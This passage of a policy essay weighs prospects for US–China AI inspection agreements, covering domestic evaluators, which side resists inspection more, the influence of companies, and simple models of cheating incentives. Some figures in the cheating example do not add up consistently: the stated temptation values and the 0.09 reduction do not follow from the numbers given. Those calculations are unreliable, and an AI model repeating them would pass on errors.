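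Relying on domestic evaluators could also reduce what foreign inspectors need to see. An AI agreement might resemble the arrangement between Euratom and the IAEA, with American evaluators examining models in the United States and Chinese evaluators examining models in China. Foreign inspectors would check only a sample of their work, using methods both sides had approved.

That would be harder in China than its regulators' formal powers suggest. Lee and Hedlin report that several ministries and agencies share oversight of AI, and that many of the most experienced technical specialists work in private research institutes. The institutes can't demand access to a company's most advanced models or inspect its internal records. Asia Society argues that both countries have a similar problem, because neither government has yet combined technical expertise and authority over national security in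 one place.

Lee and Hedlin argue that neither country's leading companies currently provide the information the incident channel would need. Even a willing government can't report an accident it doesn't know about.

But domestic access does little to address the main reasons for keeping foreigners out. A company can choose evaluators it trusts and bind them with contracts that its own courts will enforce. A foreign inspector may work for a rival government, and no contract would let the company recover a secret from that government. China's regulators have had considerable power over its AI companies for years, yet nothing suggests that this has made Beijing more willing to show foreigners what those companies do.

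Evaluators and treaty inspectors also look for different things. METR's staff can judge whether a model at Anthropic is dangerous, but they cannot discover a secret data centre elsewhere. A treaty limiting training would require inspectors to account for all of a country's large computing sites, including military ones that voluntary evaluators are unlikely to enter. So domestic evaluators' access probably makes international inspection of commercial laboratories easier to carry out, but it is poor evidence that a government will agree to such inspection.

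### Which side is more reluctant?

The United States arguably has more reason than China to refuse inspection. Most of the leading laboratories are American, so inspectors would learn more there than at Chinese ones. Bessent has said that American laboratories must keep their lead because it is the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails for much the same reason.

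American law adds further obstacles, including the two-thirds Senate vote required for treaties and the constitutional protections that complicated chemical inspections. China's government faces no comparable opposition in its legislature, and it already treats AI partly as an arms control question. The Foreign Ministry's Department of Arms Control has formal responsibility for AI, while several agencies share that responsibility in the United States.

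The case that China is more reluctant starts from its weaker position. A limit on training could lock in the American lead, and inspectors who counted China's chips would show Washington how far behind China was. They might also find chips that Chinese companies had obtained despite American controls. Bessent says China is probably many years behind in making its own chips. The Commerce Department tightened its restrictions three days before the Shenzhen meeting, including on chips that Chinese companies rent in foreign data centres.

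Beijing also has reason to suspect that American safety proposals are meant to preserve that lead. Zhao notes that Amodei combined his call to slow frontier development with measures such as blocking chip sales to China. In September the Chinese foreign ministry responded to such calls by criticising "threat narratives". Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* reports that Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, has suggested safety agreements that would probably constrain Chinese development while only modestly limiting American capabilities. The article rejects treating the dialogue as arms control at all.

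China's guarded record on nuclear arms control is also a reason to give less weight to its supportive statements about AI governance. If it regards data centres as strategic sites, its support for a global AI organisation will be weak evidence that it would let inspectors into them.

The United States therefore seems more reluctant to give an international body authority, and China more reluctant to reveal how much computing power it has. The United States probably has more to lose on weights and code for now, though that could change quickly if Chinese models caught up. A small reciprocal offer, such as a count of the chips at one commercial data centre in each country, would be an easy way to test these judgements.

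### Two states, private companies and a shared danger

The statistical accounts describe averages across many states, but an AI agreement depends on two governments, and even a strong average tendency is weak evidence of how two particular states will act. Suppose autocracies refuse inspection 33% of the time and other states 7% of the time, roughly the gap the Additional Protocol figures would imply if autocracies made up a third of the states with nuclear facilities. The chance that China and the United States would both refuse is then 0.33 × 0.07, or about 2.3%.

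If regime type made no difference and every state refused at the overall rate of 15.6%, the chance of a double refusal would be about 2.4%. A double refusal would be almost equally likely either way, so it could not show whether regime type matters. The chance that only China would refuse, as the popular expectation predicts, is 31% with the gap and 13% without it, so even that outcome would favour the popular expectation by little more than two to one.

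Most of the theories also treat the state as the only party whose consent matters. For AI, American companies nearly have a veto, since they own the data centres, employ the specialists and can lobby Congress against a law that would require them to admit inspectors. The chemical industry had similar opportunities to resist inspection but supported the Chemical Weapons Convention.

Companies can also push governments towards inspection. A laboratory that has to accept outside testing may want its foreign competitors to accept it too. Amodei and other American executives called for slower frontier development in 2026, before Washington had any plan to require it. Chinese companies probably have less power to block a decision by the party leadership, but Beijing would still hesitate to weaken firms it regards as national assets. A useful theory would have to predict which companies gain from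 inspection and how much influence they have.

A shared danger could matter more than regime type or ideological distance. Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026) attributes the survival of the unofficial talks to mutual interest rather than trust. Bessent has named uncontrollable AI agents and attacks by non-state groups as common concerns. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua warns that a government may mistake a technical failure for a deliberate attack.

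In the earlier illustration of ideological distance, states at 0 and 10 both refused an inspectorate at 5 because each would have lost 5 and gained only 4. If a common danger raised the gain to 6, both would accept, even though they would be no closer ideologically.

In Coe and Vaynman's model, a state is less tempted to cheat if it expects to lose control of the technology it is racing to build. In the earlier example, new weapons raised the value of a state's future from 4 to 7, which made the temptation to cheat 0.22. If success would therefore raise the value only to 5, the temptation falls to 0.9 × 0.1 × (5 − 4) − 0.05, or 0.04. The prospect of losing the deal's reward if the attempt succeeds lowers the value of cheating by 0.09, which is enough to deter the state even with no chance of catching an unfinished attempt.

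So a shared danger could make inspection less necessary as well as more acceptable. Sheehan's proposal, "AI safety in parallel", relies on a similar idea. He thinks that binding, enforceable agreements are probably impossible for now, but that each country can still make its own systems safer out of self-interest. Talks would help each side judge whether the other understands the risks.

This works only if both governments believe in the danger and each knows that the other does. A government that trusts its own laboratories to keep control will still see a large prize in winning and will be as tempted to cheat as before. A rival will also find it hard to tell such a government from one that is afraid, since both can sign the same statement about keeping AI under human control.
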